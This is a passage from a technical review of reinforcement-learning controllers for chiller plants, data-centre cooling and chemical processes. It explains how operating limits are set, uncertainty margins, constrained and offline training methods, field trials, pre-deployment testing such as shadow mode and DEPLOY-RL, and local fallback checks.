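Water at 47°F is therefore acceptable on the mild day but too warm on the hot one. An error in the outdoor temperature reading would also change the limit.

A small data-entry error can also do a lot of damage. If someone swaps $h_1$ and $l_1$, the formula gives a limit of 50°F in all weather, which is 5°F too loose on the hot day, and produces no error message. Someone checking a list of the five values would probably miss the mistake because each number looks plausible, but a plot of the limit against outdoor temperature would make it obvious.

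### Limits that nobody wrote down

If the listed limits contradict each other, the controller can stop. Limits that are too tight show up in comparisons with the old rules, but a missing limit may go unnoticed until the controller does something the limit would have prevented.

People know much of what belongs on the list but have not written it down. *HOFLON* (2025) reports that process plants have relied on experienced operators to manage start-ups and product changes, that these operators' knowledge is hard to document, and that many of them are retiring. Writing down lessons after incidents helps, but staff do it unevenly. At the plant in *Narrow and Deep* (2026), operators kept a journal of incidents and could add the lessons to a structured description of the plant, but nobody added the lessons from two of the four incidents that the researchers used as test cases.

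Several recent projects try to derive limits from a plant's records. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (Wu, Cao and Cao, 2025) describes such a method for tobacco conditioning. At each step, the program finds the most similar situations in a database of successful operation, averages what the plant did in them, and limits how far the new controller can depart from that average. The permitted range narrows when the program's model of the process is less certain. The team tested the method in simulation with industrial data, using model-predictive control.

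Ranges like these are cautious, but they are based on what operators did and may be much narrower than the safe range. They could therefore rule out savings like those Google made with colder water in winter.

Records can also reveal limits on combinations of variables. Fuel flow and air flow may each be within their normal range while the combination is implausible for a boiler. *Domain Consistent Industrial Decarbonisation of Global Coal Power Plants* (2025) adds inequalities for variables that normally move together, with guidance from process experts, and tests the resulting settings at a working power plant.

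Inverse constraint learning is a more general approach. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines it as recovering the limit that an expert obeys while pursuing a known reward. If an operator repeatedly passes up an energy saving, the method infers that something prohibits it, though the operator may only have been following a habit. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns to predict which states are safe without reconstructing the limits. This may produce safe behaviour, but it gives a facility manager no list of inequalities to read and correct.

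In *LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent Approach*, Zeng, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, a language model, to propose operating limits for a simulated process that makes benzene. Five runs with the same prompt gave reactor temperature ranges that were 80 to 250 K wide. Two of the five upper limits were above 977 K, which the researchers cite as the top of industrial practice, and one exceeded it by 46 K. The average of the five ranges fell within industrial practice, and the researchers regard the results as realistic. The proposals may be good enough for a search in simulation, and an engineer could use them as a first draft for a real reactor. But an upper limit that changes by tens of degrees from run to run cannot protect the reactor. Newer models may propose more consistent limits, but those limits could still be wrong.

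In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) keep the step-by-step recipe that engineers already use for a chemical process and let RL adjust only its parameters and those of the simple controllers beneath it. This avoids part of the problem because the recipe preserves the engineers' knowledge, including some that they might never have thought to write as a limit.

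### Who may change a limit

In Luo and colleagues' trials, the developers worked with Trane and the facility managers to relax limits that conflicted or were too tight. The managers also chose some of the values in the formulas, and those values could change over time. The published account does not describe a formal approval procedure.

Different people should probably be responsible for different limits. A facility manager can reasonably decide to let a building run a degree warmer. The minimum flow through a chiller protects the machine, so a change to it should involve someone who knows the machine's design. The developers of the learned controller should not loosen either limit on their own, because looser limits give the controller more room to save energy, which makes their results look better.

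Ramirez and colleagues argue that raising a written limit visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight also relaxes it but can pass for routine tuning. An operator can understand a change in a limit from 45 to 47°F, and the change can be logged with a name, a date and a reason. The other limits then need to be checked, because changing one can create a conflict with another.

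## How the learned controller chooses an action within the limits

Luo and colleagues describe in detail how a learned controller picks an action in a working cooling plant. Every five minutes, their algorithm, BCOOLER, checks a long list of possible actions and removes those that break a limit or seem likely to. It usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a margin for uncertainty. Other methods build the limits into training or learn entirely from the plant's records, and some have also controlled real equipment.

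### Predicting what an action will do

The controller's neural networks take in 50 sensor readings and the 12 values that make up a possible action. They produce 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, and the other 24 concern the readings that have observation constraints. For these, the networks predict the highest value the reading will reach in those 15 minutes if the limit is a maximum, or the lowest if it is a minimum.

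The training examples come from the plant's history. For each five-minute step, the software looks up what happened over the following 15 minutes and adjusts the networks to predict it better. Many RL methods instead use a discounted total over a longer future. Luo and colleagues preferred a fixed horizon partly because facility managers find it easier to understand than a discount factor. The drawback is that the networks' predictions leave out any effect that arrives after 15 minutes.

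BCOOLER uses ten networks with the same structure. Each starts from different random weights and receives the training data in a different order. The prediction is the average of their ten outputs, and the uncertainty estimate is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the outputs spread. The outputs tend to be close together for situations that are common in the data and further apart for unfamiliar ones.

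### Filtering the candidates

The 12 quantities can combine in about 10 million ways, even with four values for each continuous quantity, and the controller has to decide within a minute of receiving new readings. BCOOLER therefore builds the combinations one quantity at a time and drops any that break an action constraint along the way. This leaves about 100,000 candidates, most of them small changes from the current settings.

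The networks then make their 25 predictions for every candidate. Let $\mu$ be the average prediction for a reading, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $u$ the upper limit. A candidate stays on the list only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

$\alpha$ sets the size of the safety margin, and the team used $\alpha = 1$. The table shows the test for three invented candidates, with a limit of 45°F. The last column is calculated assuming normally distributed prediction errors with the stated standard deviation.

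| Predicted peak (°F) | Standard deviation (°F) | Peak plus margin (°F) | Result | Chance of exceeding 45°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.2 | 0.5 | 44.7 | Passes | 5% |
| 44.5 | 0.5 | 45.0 | Just passes | 16% |
| 44.6 | 0.6 | 45.2 | Fails | 25% |

The candidate at 44.6°F fails this test even though its predicted peak is below the limit. A candidate has to pass for all 24 readings, and if no candidate passes, the plant returns to its conventional controller.

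### Choosing among the permitted actions

BCOOLER also adds a margin when it compares energy use. Suppose two candidate actions remain. The networks predict 500 kW for the first, with a standard deviation of 10 kW, and 480 kW for the second, with a standard deviation of 40 kW. With $\alpha = 1$, the controller compares 510 kW with 520 kW and picks the first.

The controller is cautious about the 480 kW action, even though that action is more likely than not to use less power, because the controller is choosing from thousands of candidates. If 1,000 actions would all really use 500 kW, and their predictions had independent errors with a standard deviation of 40 kW, the lowest prediction would typically be about 370 kW. A controller that simply picked the lowest prediction would expect a saving of 130 kW that does not exist. Subtracting points for uncertainty makes the controller less likely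 to choose an action because its power use was underestimated.

In 5% of decisions, the controller rewards uncertainty instead of penalizing it. The two actions then score as if they used 490 and 440 kW, so the uncertain one scores better. The controller picks at random from the permitted candidates, with a higher chance of picking those with better scores. It makes 288 decisions in a full day, so about 14 of them are experiments.

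Such experiments, called exploration, show whether the controller's uncertain predictions were right. BCOOLER explores only among candidates that have already passed the tests for both kinds of constraint. An experiment may waste some energy, but the controller does not relax any limit to run it.

### How much protection the margin gives

An action that barely passes with $\alpha = 1$ has about a 16% chance of breaking the limit, even if the normal error model is exactly right. With $\alpha = 2$ the chance falls to about 2.3%, and with $\alpha = 3$ to about 0.13%. A larger margin also rules out more actions. With $\alpha = 2$, the candidate at 44.2°F in the table would fail too.

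Most permitted actions are safer than one that only just meets the limit, because they are further from it. However, warmer water often saves energy, so a controller that minimises energy use will tend to pick actions near the limit. An action can also be close to several limits at once. If it only just meets three of them and the errors are independent, the chance of breaking at least one is about 40%.

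A bigger weakness is that the networks' predictions can be close together and still be wrong. All ten networks learn from the same data, so a faulty sensor or a missing input can cause the same error in all of them. For example, the team's early models ignored the actions, and ten such networks could make nearly identical predictions for an action without capturing its effect.

The networks also predict an average outcome, and real outcomes vary around it as weather and load change. Suppose the networks predict an average peak of 44.9°F, with a standard deviation of 0.05°F between their predictions. The action passes because the sum, 44.95°F, is below the 45°F limit. But if actual peaks vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 42%. Collecting more data does not solve this, because it can bring the networks' predictions closer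 together without making the weather more predictable.

A sounder margin would be based on the prediction errors for days outside the training data, which Luo and colleagues did not publish. They could accept small violations of the observation constraints, and they made manual adjustments when the filter did not work well enough. A margin of one standard deviation may therefore have been reasonable for their buildings, but it would be a poor choice for a pressure vessel.

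### Learning while the plant runs

The team retrained the networks every day, using data through the most recent day. If the controller acted on a wrong prediction, it could therefore record the result and make a better prediction the next day.

The team eventually trained the networks only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although it had about ten times as much from the conventional controller. When the older data was included, the networks could not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The team suspected that the conventional controller's fixed rules had changed several things together, so the networks could not separate their effects.

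Daily learning also let the controller compensate for a badly calibrated sensor. The temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a supply reading of 45°F.

This saved energy within the written limit, but it depends on the sensor error staying the same. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47°F would produce water at 47°F, and the networks would need new data to learn the change. The team found one such sudden jump in the plant's records after a recalibration.

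The developers used expert knowledge and an analysis of past data to write a separate rule for how many chillers to run. They did not leave this choice to the networks, which predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Because of the two-hour rule on switching, turning a chiller off safely meant predicting the load much further ahead. Once the number of chillers was set, BCOOLER searched for the other settings.

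### The two live trials

In the three-month trials, Luo and colleagues recorded the 9% saving at the university and the 13% saving at the complex with shops and apartments.

The learned controller and Trane's rules ran on alternate days, so both had similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the controllers only within each group.

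This is a strong design for a field trial, but the savings may not hold all year. Both trials ran as the seasons were changing. The controller saved more in cool weather and at low load, probably because a plant running near full capacity leaves it few choices. Savings also grew during the trial shown in the published graph. The team suggested three possible reasons: more training data, software fixes during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement.

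The two controllers kept to the observation constraints about equally well. This is reassuring about replacing one with the other, but it does not show how likely a rare, large violation is.

The trials tested the whole system, including the hand-written chiller rule and the engineers' repairs. The team ran no ablations, which remove one part at a time to measure its contribution, so it is unknown how much of the saving came from the networks, the uncertainty margins or the chiller rule. Each reduced version would have had to run alongside the full system long enough to cover a range of weather.

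### Training against a cost limit

BCOOLER checks each action just before using it. Many research methods instead train a policy that is meant to stay within the limits by itself, so the plant needs to run only one neural network. They usually start from the constrained Markov decision process described earlier, which limits the average total cost to a budget $d$.

The Lagrangian method is the one mentioned there that subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight, $\lambda$, during training:

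$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,(r_t - \lambda c_t)\right] + \lambda d$$

The training program alternates between improving the policy for the current weight and adjusting the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\right)$$

Here $J_C$ is the policy's average total cost and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a "learned price" of breaking the limit. Because the weight is learned, the designer does not have to choose the penalty.

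The weight adjusts slowly. If the budget is 12, the policy's cost is 20 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.8 per update and reaches 8 after ten. If the cost then drops to 10, the weight falls by only 0.2 per update, so the policy stays too cautious for many updates. Eventually the weight becomes too low and the cost rises above the budget again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this update acts like the integral part of a PID controller because it adds up past errors. They added the proportional and derivative parts, which reduced the swings in simulated tests. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes unstable weights as a widely recognised difficulty, and the instability gets worse when a network sets a different weight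 for each state.

The policy breaks the limit during these swings. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that the Lagrangian method may be unsuitable where safety matters during training. Su and colleagues class it among the methods that encourage a controller to respect limits but don't guarantee that it will, even after training.

Constrained policy optimisation tries to keep the policy near the limit throughout training. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, allow each update to change the policy only slightly, and they require the estimated cost of the new policy to stay within the budget. If the old policy met the limit, the new one satisfies

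$$J_C \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The symbol $\delta$ is the largest average change allowed in the policy, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the new policy's choice of action could change the expected cost in the worst state.

The guarantee can be very loose. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the cost could exceed the budget by about 1.3. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives more weight to later costs, it could exceed the budget by 140. The guarantee also covers only the average cost, so it has the weakness of average limits described earlier.

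Achiam and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking robots. Each update needs new experience from the current policy, which is quick to collect in a simulator but slow on a real plant. Luo and colleagues collected 300 samples a day, and at that rate a batch of 10,000 would take about a month.

Luo and colleagues decided against a policy network partly because they would have had to tune the rewards until its outputs met all their constraints. If a manager lowers a temperature limit from 45 to 44°F, BCOOLER's search can apply the new limit in its next decision, whereas a policy trained to respect 45°F would probably need more training.

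### Learning only from records

Offline RL learns a policy from a fixed set of records, without trying any actions on the plant during training. This avoids dangerous experiments, but training can't correct a wrong prediction about an action that is missing from the records. Suppose the records only show the fans running at 60 to 80% of full speed. If the program wrongly predicts excellent results at 30%, training will push the policy towards 30%. If the controller learned on the plant instead, it would try 30% and the actual results would soon correct the prediction.

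Most offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to control the fans and water valves of cooling units in a commercial data centre in China. In simplified form, their training looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$w\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2 - \ell(s,\pi(s))$$

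The first term, weighted by $w$, favours actions with a high predicted total reward, $Q$. The second penalises departures from the recorded action $a$. The third, $\ell$, compares two models of the room's temperatures, one running forwards in time and the other backwards. The laws of physics should make the two consistent, so a mismatch suggests that the prediction for that action is unreliable.

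This system represents the temperature limit as a penalty in the reward. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, the penalty is proportional to $\ln(1+e^{T-25})$, where $T$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius and 25°C is the limit. The logarithm is about 0.1 at 23°C, 0.7 at 25°C and 2.1 at 27°C. Because the penalty starts below the limit, it encourages the policy to keep temperatures some distance below 25°C.

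Zhan and colleagues trained their controller on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms. The operator first let it control four cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. They reported no violations of the safety or operating limits in more than 2,000 hours of operation in 2024. For each unit of energy the servers used, the cooling units used 14 to 21% less energy than they did under PID control.

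The percentages are large partly because they apply to a small part of the cooling system. In one room, full control cut the units' consumption from about 6.0 to 4.9 kWh for every 100 kWh used by the servers, a saving equal to just over 1% of the servers' electricity use. The learned controller did not operate the chillers or cooling towers. The team checked that the incoming water temperature and the speed of the water pumps stayed steady when it took over.

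The comparison is also weaker than one that alternates the controllers daily. The highest savings, 20 and 21%, come from comparing one- to two-day runs of the learned controller in autumn with a few hours of PID control on two days in May. A longer test ran the learned controller for two weeks and then PID for two weeks. It covered only four units, but the learned controller was more efficient at every level of server load.

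The lack of violations is encouraging but does not rule out rare failures. If violations happen independently and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of one about every 670 hours. The PID controllers also stayed below 25°C during the two-week comparison, so that test does not show that either type of controller was safer.

The team did find clear differences on a small test system with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. Two competing learned controllers saved energy but let the air get too warm. Zhan and colleagues' controller stayed within the limit in every six-hour run, and still did when they multiplied the temperature penalty by five and by ten. Penalties may be easier to set here than in Luo and colleagues' plants because there are fewer kinds of limit to balance.

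Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe problems with learning from records at two hotels. They first used one hotel's records to build a simulator that looked up similar moments in the past. In the records, hot rooms tended to have open cooling valves, because the old controller opened the valves when rooms were hot. On some units, the simulator therefore predicted that opening the valve would make the room hotter. At the other hotel, simulated energy use moved in the opposite direction to the valve on 26 of 45 units.

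The team then dropped the simulator and trained directly on the records. With a standard algorithm, the valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from those of the existing controller. Their current version keeps each new policy close to the one already installed and learns a little every night. So far, the system has only logged its recommendations without carrying them out, so there are no measured savings.

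### Newer trials on real equipment

Most learned controllers for buildings have never been used in a real building. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of the studies it covered had tested a controller in a real building. The newer trials are mostly small, and their results are mixed.

The least encouraging example comes from a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the factory's heating network, which includes two combined heat and power units, a boiler and heat storage. The developers trained it in a simulator that they had calibrated with factory data. Over 90 simulated days, it cut operating costs to 7.2 cents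 per kilowatt-hour, from 8.8 cents under the existing rules.

In three days on the real system, the learned controller cost slightly more to run than the rules, at 8.6 cents against 8.3. Three days is too short to settle the difference in cost, particularly as the storage tanks started at different temperatures. The supply temperature fell short of its target by 3.5°C on average, about three times the 1.1°C shortfall under the rules, whereas the simulator had predicted a smaller shortfall than under the rules. The simulator had seemed fairly accurate in an earlier two-day check, with errors of 5 to 6% in total gas and electricity use.

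In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning (RL) and model-predictive control for a month each in an occupied house. Compared with a constant setpoint, RL saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%) and model-predictive control saved 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%). These intervals are too wide to show which method is better. RL took less work to set up, but the team had difficulty finding a safe initial policy.

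Longer trials would narrow these ranges. Ali and colleagues calculate that, for their hotel system, it would take around four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within about half its value at 68% confidence, and about four months to do the same for a 5% saving.

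## Testing a controller before it is given control

Before a learned controller runs any equipment, a team can test it on the plant's records, in a simulator, and alongside the working plant. Each test leaves out some part of live control, so teams usually combine several and then hand over control in stages. A recent method, DEPLOY-RL, adds a statistical guarantee to the decision to approve a controller, but the guarantee is weaker than it first appears.

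### Tests on the plant's records

The cheapest way to test a new controller is to estimate from past data how it would have performed. The records only show what followed the old controller's actions, so the estimate has to correct for the difference between the two. Bloor and colleagues give the basic method, importance sampling, in their *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*:

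$$\text{estimate} = \frac{w_1 G_1 + w_2 G_2 + \dots + w_M G_M}{M}, \qquad w_m = \prod_{t \text{ in period } m} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$G_m$ is the total reward in recorded period $m$, $w_m$ is the weight given to that period, $\pi$ is the new controller and $\pi_\beta$ is the old one. Each fraction compares how likely each controller is to take the recorded action, so periods that resemble the new controller's behaviour count for more.

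Most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same state. If the new controller would certainly have acted differently at one step, that fraction is zero and the whole period contributes nothing to the estimate. With a decision every five minutes, one disagreement among a day's 288 decisions removes the full day. The method can then evaluate little except a copy of the old controller. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports the same failure in systems that rank items for users. The estimate also assumes that the plant has not changed since the records were made, although equipment wears with use.

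Checking a model's predictions against recorded outcomes is easier but has a similar weakness. Luo and colleagues' early models would have passed this check, as they predicted well even though they ignored the actions altogether. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) makes the general point that a model can predict what usually happens under the old policy without capturing the consequences of alternative actions.

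### Testing the response to one action

Luo and colleagues addressed this by directly testing how the models responded to actions. They used the plant's history and help from cooling experts to identify a few dozen relationships that a good model should reproduce, such as how power use changes with the number of chillers at low load. They then took the inputs recorded at a given moment, changed one action while keeping every other input the same, and compared the predicted effect with the expected one.

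One test starts with the chillers set to 42°F and moves the setpoint up or down by 0.5°F. If engineers expect the warmer setting to save 8 kW, a model that ignores the setpoint will predict no change in power. Its error on this test is the full 8 kW, even if it predicts the plant's total power well.

The tests soon became too numerous to inspect by hand, so the team averaged them into one score, where lower is better:

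$$\text{score} = \operatorname*{mean}_{r}\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{d}\; \frac{|\text{predicted effect}_{d,r} - \text{expected effect}_{d,r}|}{n_r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is a relationship, $d$ is a recorded moment, and $n_r$ puts errors in kilowatts, degrees and gallons per minute on a common scale. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

To improve the score, the team gave each group of predictions only the actions that directly affect it and a few relevant measurements. This sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. The team accepted this because the controller has to compare actions, and a model that is slightly less accurate overall can still be much better for comparing them.

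The score can miss errors in a model. Some of the expected effects came from the same records that had caused the models' errors, although the team compared only moments with similar load or weather. Each test changes a single action, so an error in the predicted effect of two actions together could go unnoticed. Averaging can also hide a serious mistake. A model with an error of 0.1 on nine relationships and 1.5 on the tenth scores 0.24, slightly better than a model with 0.25 on all ten. If the tenth relationship concerns a safety limit, the second model is probably the better choice. Setting a separate maximum error for each important relationship would reveal such a mistake.

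### Simulators and digital twins

A simulator can show what happens after an action that has never been tried on the plant. A digital twin is a simulator matched to one particular plant. Building either takes a lot of work, and Zhan and colleagues list the lack of reliable simulators among the main obstacles in data centre cooling.

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator during their trials. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes one that several of them later helped to build. The simulator combines equations for chillers, pumps and cooling towers with commercial software that calculates the flow of water and heat. In both the simulation and the real plant used for comparison, running one chiller took less power than running two at low load, but more at high load.

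Chervonyi and colleagues say that their checks were not exhaustive and that they had not yet tried a controller from the simulator on a real plant. The simulator took about ten seconds to compute each five-minute step, so simulating a year would take about 12 days. They tested three RL algorithms on four small tasks, such as choosing the number of chillers, and only one found the best policy in all four.

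In the Darmstadt factory trial, the simulator had reproduced the plant's energy totals fairly well, but it predicted an average supply temperature shortfall of 0.9°C under the learned controller, about a quarter of the actual shortfall. Lademann and colleagues report that several parameters had ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges during calibration, which suggested an error in the model or the measurements. Accurate energy totals are weak evidence that a simulator predicts temperatures accurately, so a team should check the simulator's predictions of the quantities that have limits.

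### Running alongside the plant

In shadow mode, the learned controller receives live sensor data and proposes actions, but the conventional controller keeps running the plant. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulation benchmark based on the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer, outlines a plan for moving a controller from simulation to real use. The controller would first run on a small physical test rig, then in shadow mode in a data centre, and finally control a non-critical part of the cooling under supervision.

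Shadow mode can expose missing readings, mismatched units, slow calculations and proposals that break a written limit, but it cannot show the effect of a proposal that nobody carries out. *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (2026) reports this limitation in a test of a controller that switches off radio cells to save energy. Using a week of real data, the researchers could estimate how many more hours cells would be switched off, but not the effect on users' data speeds.

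A controller may also face different situations in testing than in control. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that tests on recorded driving place the program in situations created by the human driver, whereas in control it faces the results of its own decisions. The same problem can arise in a chiller plant. Suppose the conventional controller holds the water at 44°F and the learned controller always proposes a setting 1°F warmer than the current one. In shadow mode, it proposes a harmless 45°F every time. Once in control, it could follow 45°F with 46°F and then 47°F.

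### Advice and staged handover

If operators carry out a controller's proposals themselves, the team can see the real effects while a person reviews each action. ENEOS Materials did this at a Japanese chemical plant, with a controller that Yokogawa had trained in a simulator. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by Yokogawa, engineers first reviewed the controller's behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain what it did or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. This fit their routine, since they were already adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes.

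Good results while a controller only advises operators are only partial evidence that it will perform well in direct control. Operators reject the advice that looks worst, so the trial doesn't show what that advice would have done, and the results depend on the operators as well as the controller. A six-month trial can also miss the hottest or coldest part of the year.

In a staged handover, the controller first gets direct control of a small part of the plant. Zhan and colleagues, for example, moved from four cooling units to six and then to the whole room. Staging limits the damage from a mistake, but the units still under conventional control may compensate for the learned controller's errors, so success with four of ten units is only partial evidence of how it would perform with all ten.

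### DEPLOY-RL: approve, reject or abstain

None of these tests comes with a rule for how much evidence is enough. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose one for controllers that have finished training. The operator first writes a deployment contract with four parts:

- The operating conditions that the controller must handle, and how likely each one is. In the experiments, 70% were normal and 30% were stressed, for instance by sensor noise, delays or drift.
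- The highest acceptable failure rate across those conditions, $\epsilon$, set at 5%.
- The highest acceptable probability of approving an unsafe controller, $\alpha$, set at 10%.
- The fallback controller, such as PID or model-predictive control (MPC).

Each simulated run gets a score of

$$f = 1 - (0.5\,v + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,r)$$

where $v$ is the rate of limit violations, $c$ measures the worst 5% of outcomes and $r$ is the recovery time as a fraction of the run. A run fails if $f$ is below 0.8. A violation rate of 10% costs only 0.05, so a run can break limits and still pass. The contract would need a stricter score for a limit that the plant must never cross.

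The software then searches for conditions where the controller starts to fail. After 50 initial runs, it fits a statistical model that estimates the score for untried conditions and the uncertainty of each estimate. For each new test, it favours conditions with an estimated score near 0.8, high uncertainty and a high probability under the contract. This method took an average of 152 simulated runs per controller, compared with 185 for the alternative that needed the fewest.

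A neural network turns the search results into a predicted risk, $\hat{p}$, that the controller is unsafe. To calibrate it, Jang and colleagues used 500 other controllers and classed each one as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of fresh conditions drawn from the contract. For an unsafe controller, the network's error is $1-\hat{p}$; for a safe one it counts as zero, because overestimating risk is only overcautious. The margin $q$ is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors, so about 90% are no larger. With an invented margin of 0.02, the rule works as follows:

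| Predicted risk | Risk plus margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | Deploy, because the total is at most 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | Abstain, because only the total exceeds 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | Do not deploy, because the prediction alone exceeds 0.05 |

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a digital twin of a papermaking process and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the baseline they treat as the best. The method approved or rejected 88.6% of controllers, a share called its coverage. When the researchers adjusted all the methods to 85% coverage, the gap was smaller, at 4.8% against 7.2% for the closest competitor.

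When the method could not abstain, its false-approval rate rose to 16.4%. But abstaining alone does not make the plant safe. In the same comparison, the rate was 22.3% for ordinary PID control and 11.2% for a cautious form of MPC, the type of controller used as the fallback.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the probability that a controller is both approved and unsafe to 10%. An operator who has just received an approval needs a different number, the probability that an approved controller is unsafe:

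$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{P(\text{approved and unsafe})}{P(\text{approved})} \le \frac{0.10}{P(\text{approved})}$$

If the method approves half of all controllers, up to 20% of the approved ones could be unsafe, rising to 50% if it approves only one in five. The measured 4.4% is much lower than either figure, but it is an experimental result and is not guaranteed.

The guarantee can also hold without any useful testing. If only 8% of the candidate controllers are unsafe, a rule that approves all of them stays within the 10% limit.

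A controller that counts as safe may still fail in up to 5% of conditions. The papermaking runs last eight hours. If real conditions matched the contract, a controller that failed in 4% of runs would fail about once every eight days of continuous operation.

The calculation is valid only if new controllers resemble those in the calibration set, as if all had been drawn from the same pool. Jang and colleagues made their 500 controllers by training 18 configurations with about 28 random seeds each. A company that trains 50 controllers and submits the one with the best simulated results breaks this assumption, because those results may be partly due to errors in the simulator.

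The contract also has to describe the real plant accurately. False approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the rate at 30% to 9.2%. These tests were simulated, and a controller like the one in Darmstadt could pass because the simulator underestimates its temperature errors. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the twin's accuracy and running the controller in shadow mode as well.

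### Approval after retraining

An approval applies only to the version that the team tested. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, so Monday's tests did not cover the version running on Friday. Their score for responses to actions is quick enough to repeat each night, but they do not say whether every daily version had to reach a passing score.

Repeating DEPLOY-RL daily would be harder. If each of its 152 runs covered one day in a simulator as slow as Chervonyi and colleagues', the search would take about five days on one machine. Jang and colleagues also note that the guarantee's assumptions fail if training changes over time. Even if the assumptions held, a 10% limit for each version would allow an average of three unsafe approvals in 30 days.

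Even if the controller is frozen and no new versions are made, the plant still changes. During Luo and colleagues' trials, engineers made several changes to the software that turns the controller's actions into equipment commands. Cleaning a heat exchanger or recalibrating a sensor can also suddenly make old predictions wrong. In Darmstadt, Lademann and colleagues expect that major changes to the plant could require revising the simulator, retraining the controller and searching again for good training settings.

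One sensible approach is to treat each retrained version as a new candidate and keep the last approved version running until the candidate passes. Routine retraining might require only the automatic tests and a comparison of the two versions' proposed actions on recent data. A change to the equipment, the limits or the available actions might also require a new shadow period. Fixed limits in the local control system do not depend on the networks, so they stay in force whichever version is running.

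## The local check before an action is carried out, and the return to conventional control

The learned controller applies its own limits to every action, and the plant's control system then tests the action before carrying it out. If an action fails the test, or the learned controller stops working properly, the conventional controller can take over again. Luo and colleagues published the conditions for this fallback in their two buildings, but not how often it happened. Engineers developed most of these methods for aircraft, factories and ordinary process control before learned controllers existed.

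### Why the plant checks an action again

An action that was safe when the learned controller chose it may no longer be safe when it reaches the equipment. Google's controller runs in the cloud, and the network link can fail or deliver a command late. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the American cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies in six other countries, warns that cloud connections can cause delays and give attackers new ways in. An attacker who altered the cloud software could switch off its safety test, but the commands would still have to pass the local check.

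CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out and gives outside systems no standing connection into its network. But a learned controller needs some way to send setpoints into that network. The local check can restrict this access by accepting only a fixed list of values, such as the 12 quantities in one of Luo and colleagues' plants.

The site also has newer information about its equipment than the cloud software, which may still list a pump as available ten minutes after a technician took it out of service.

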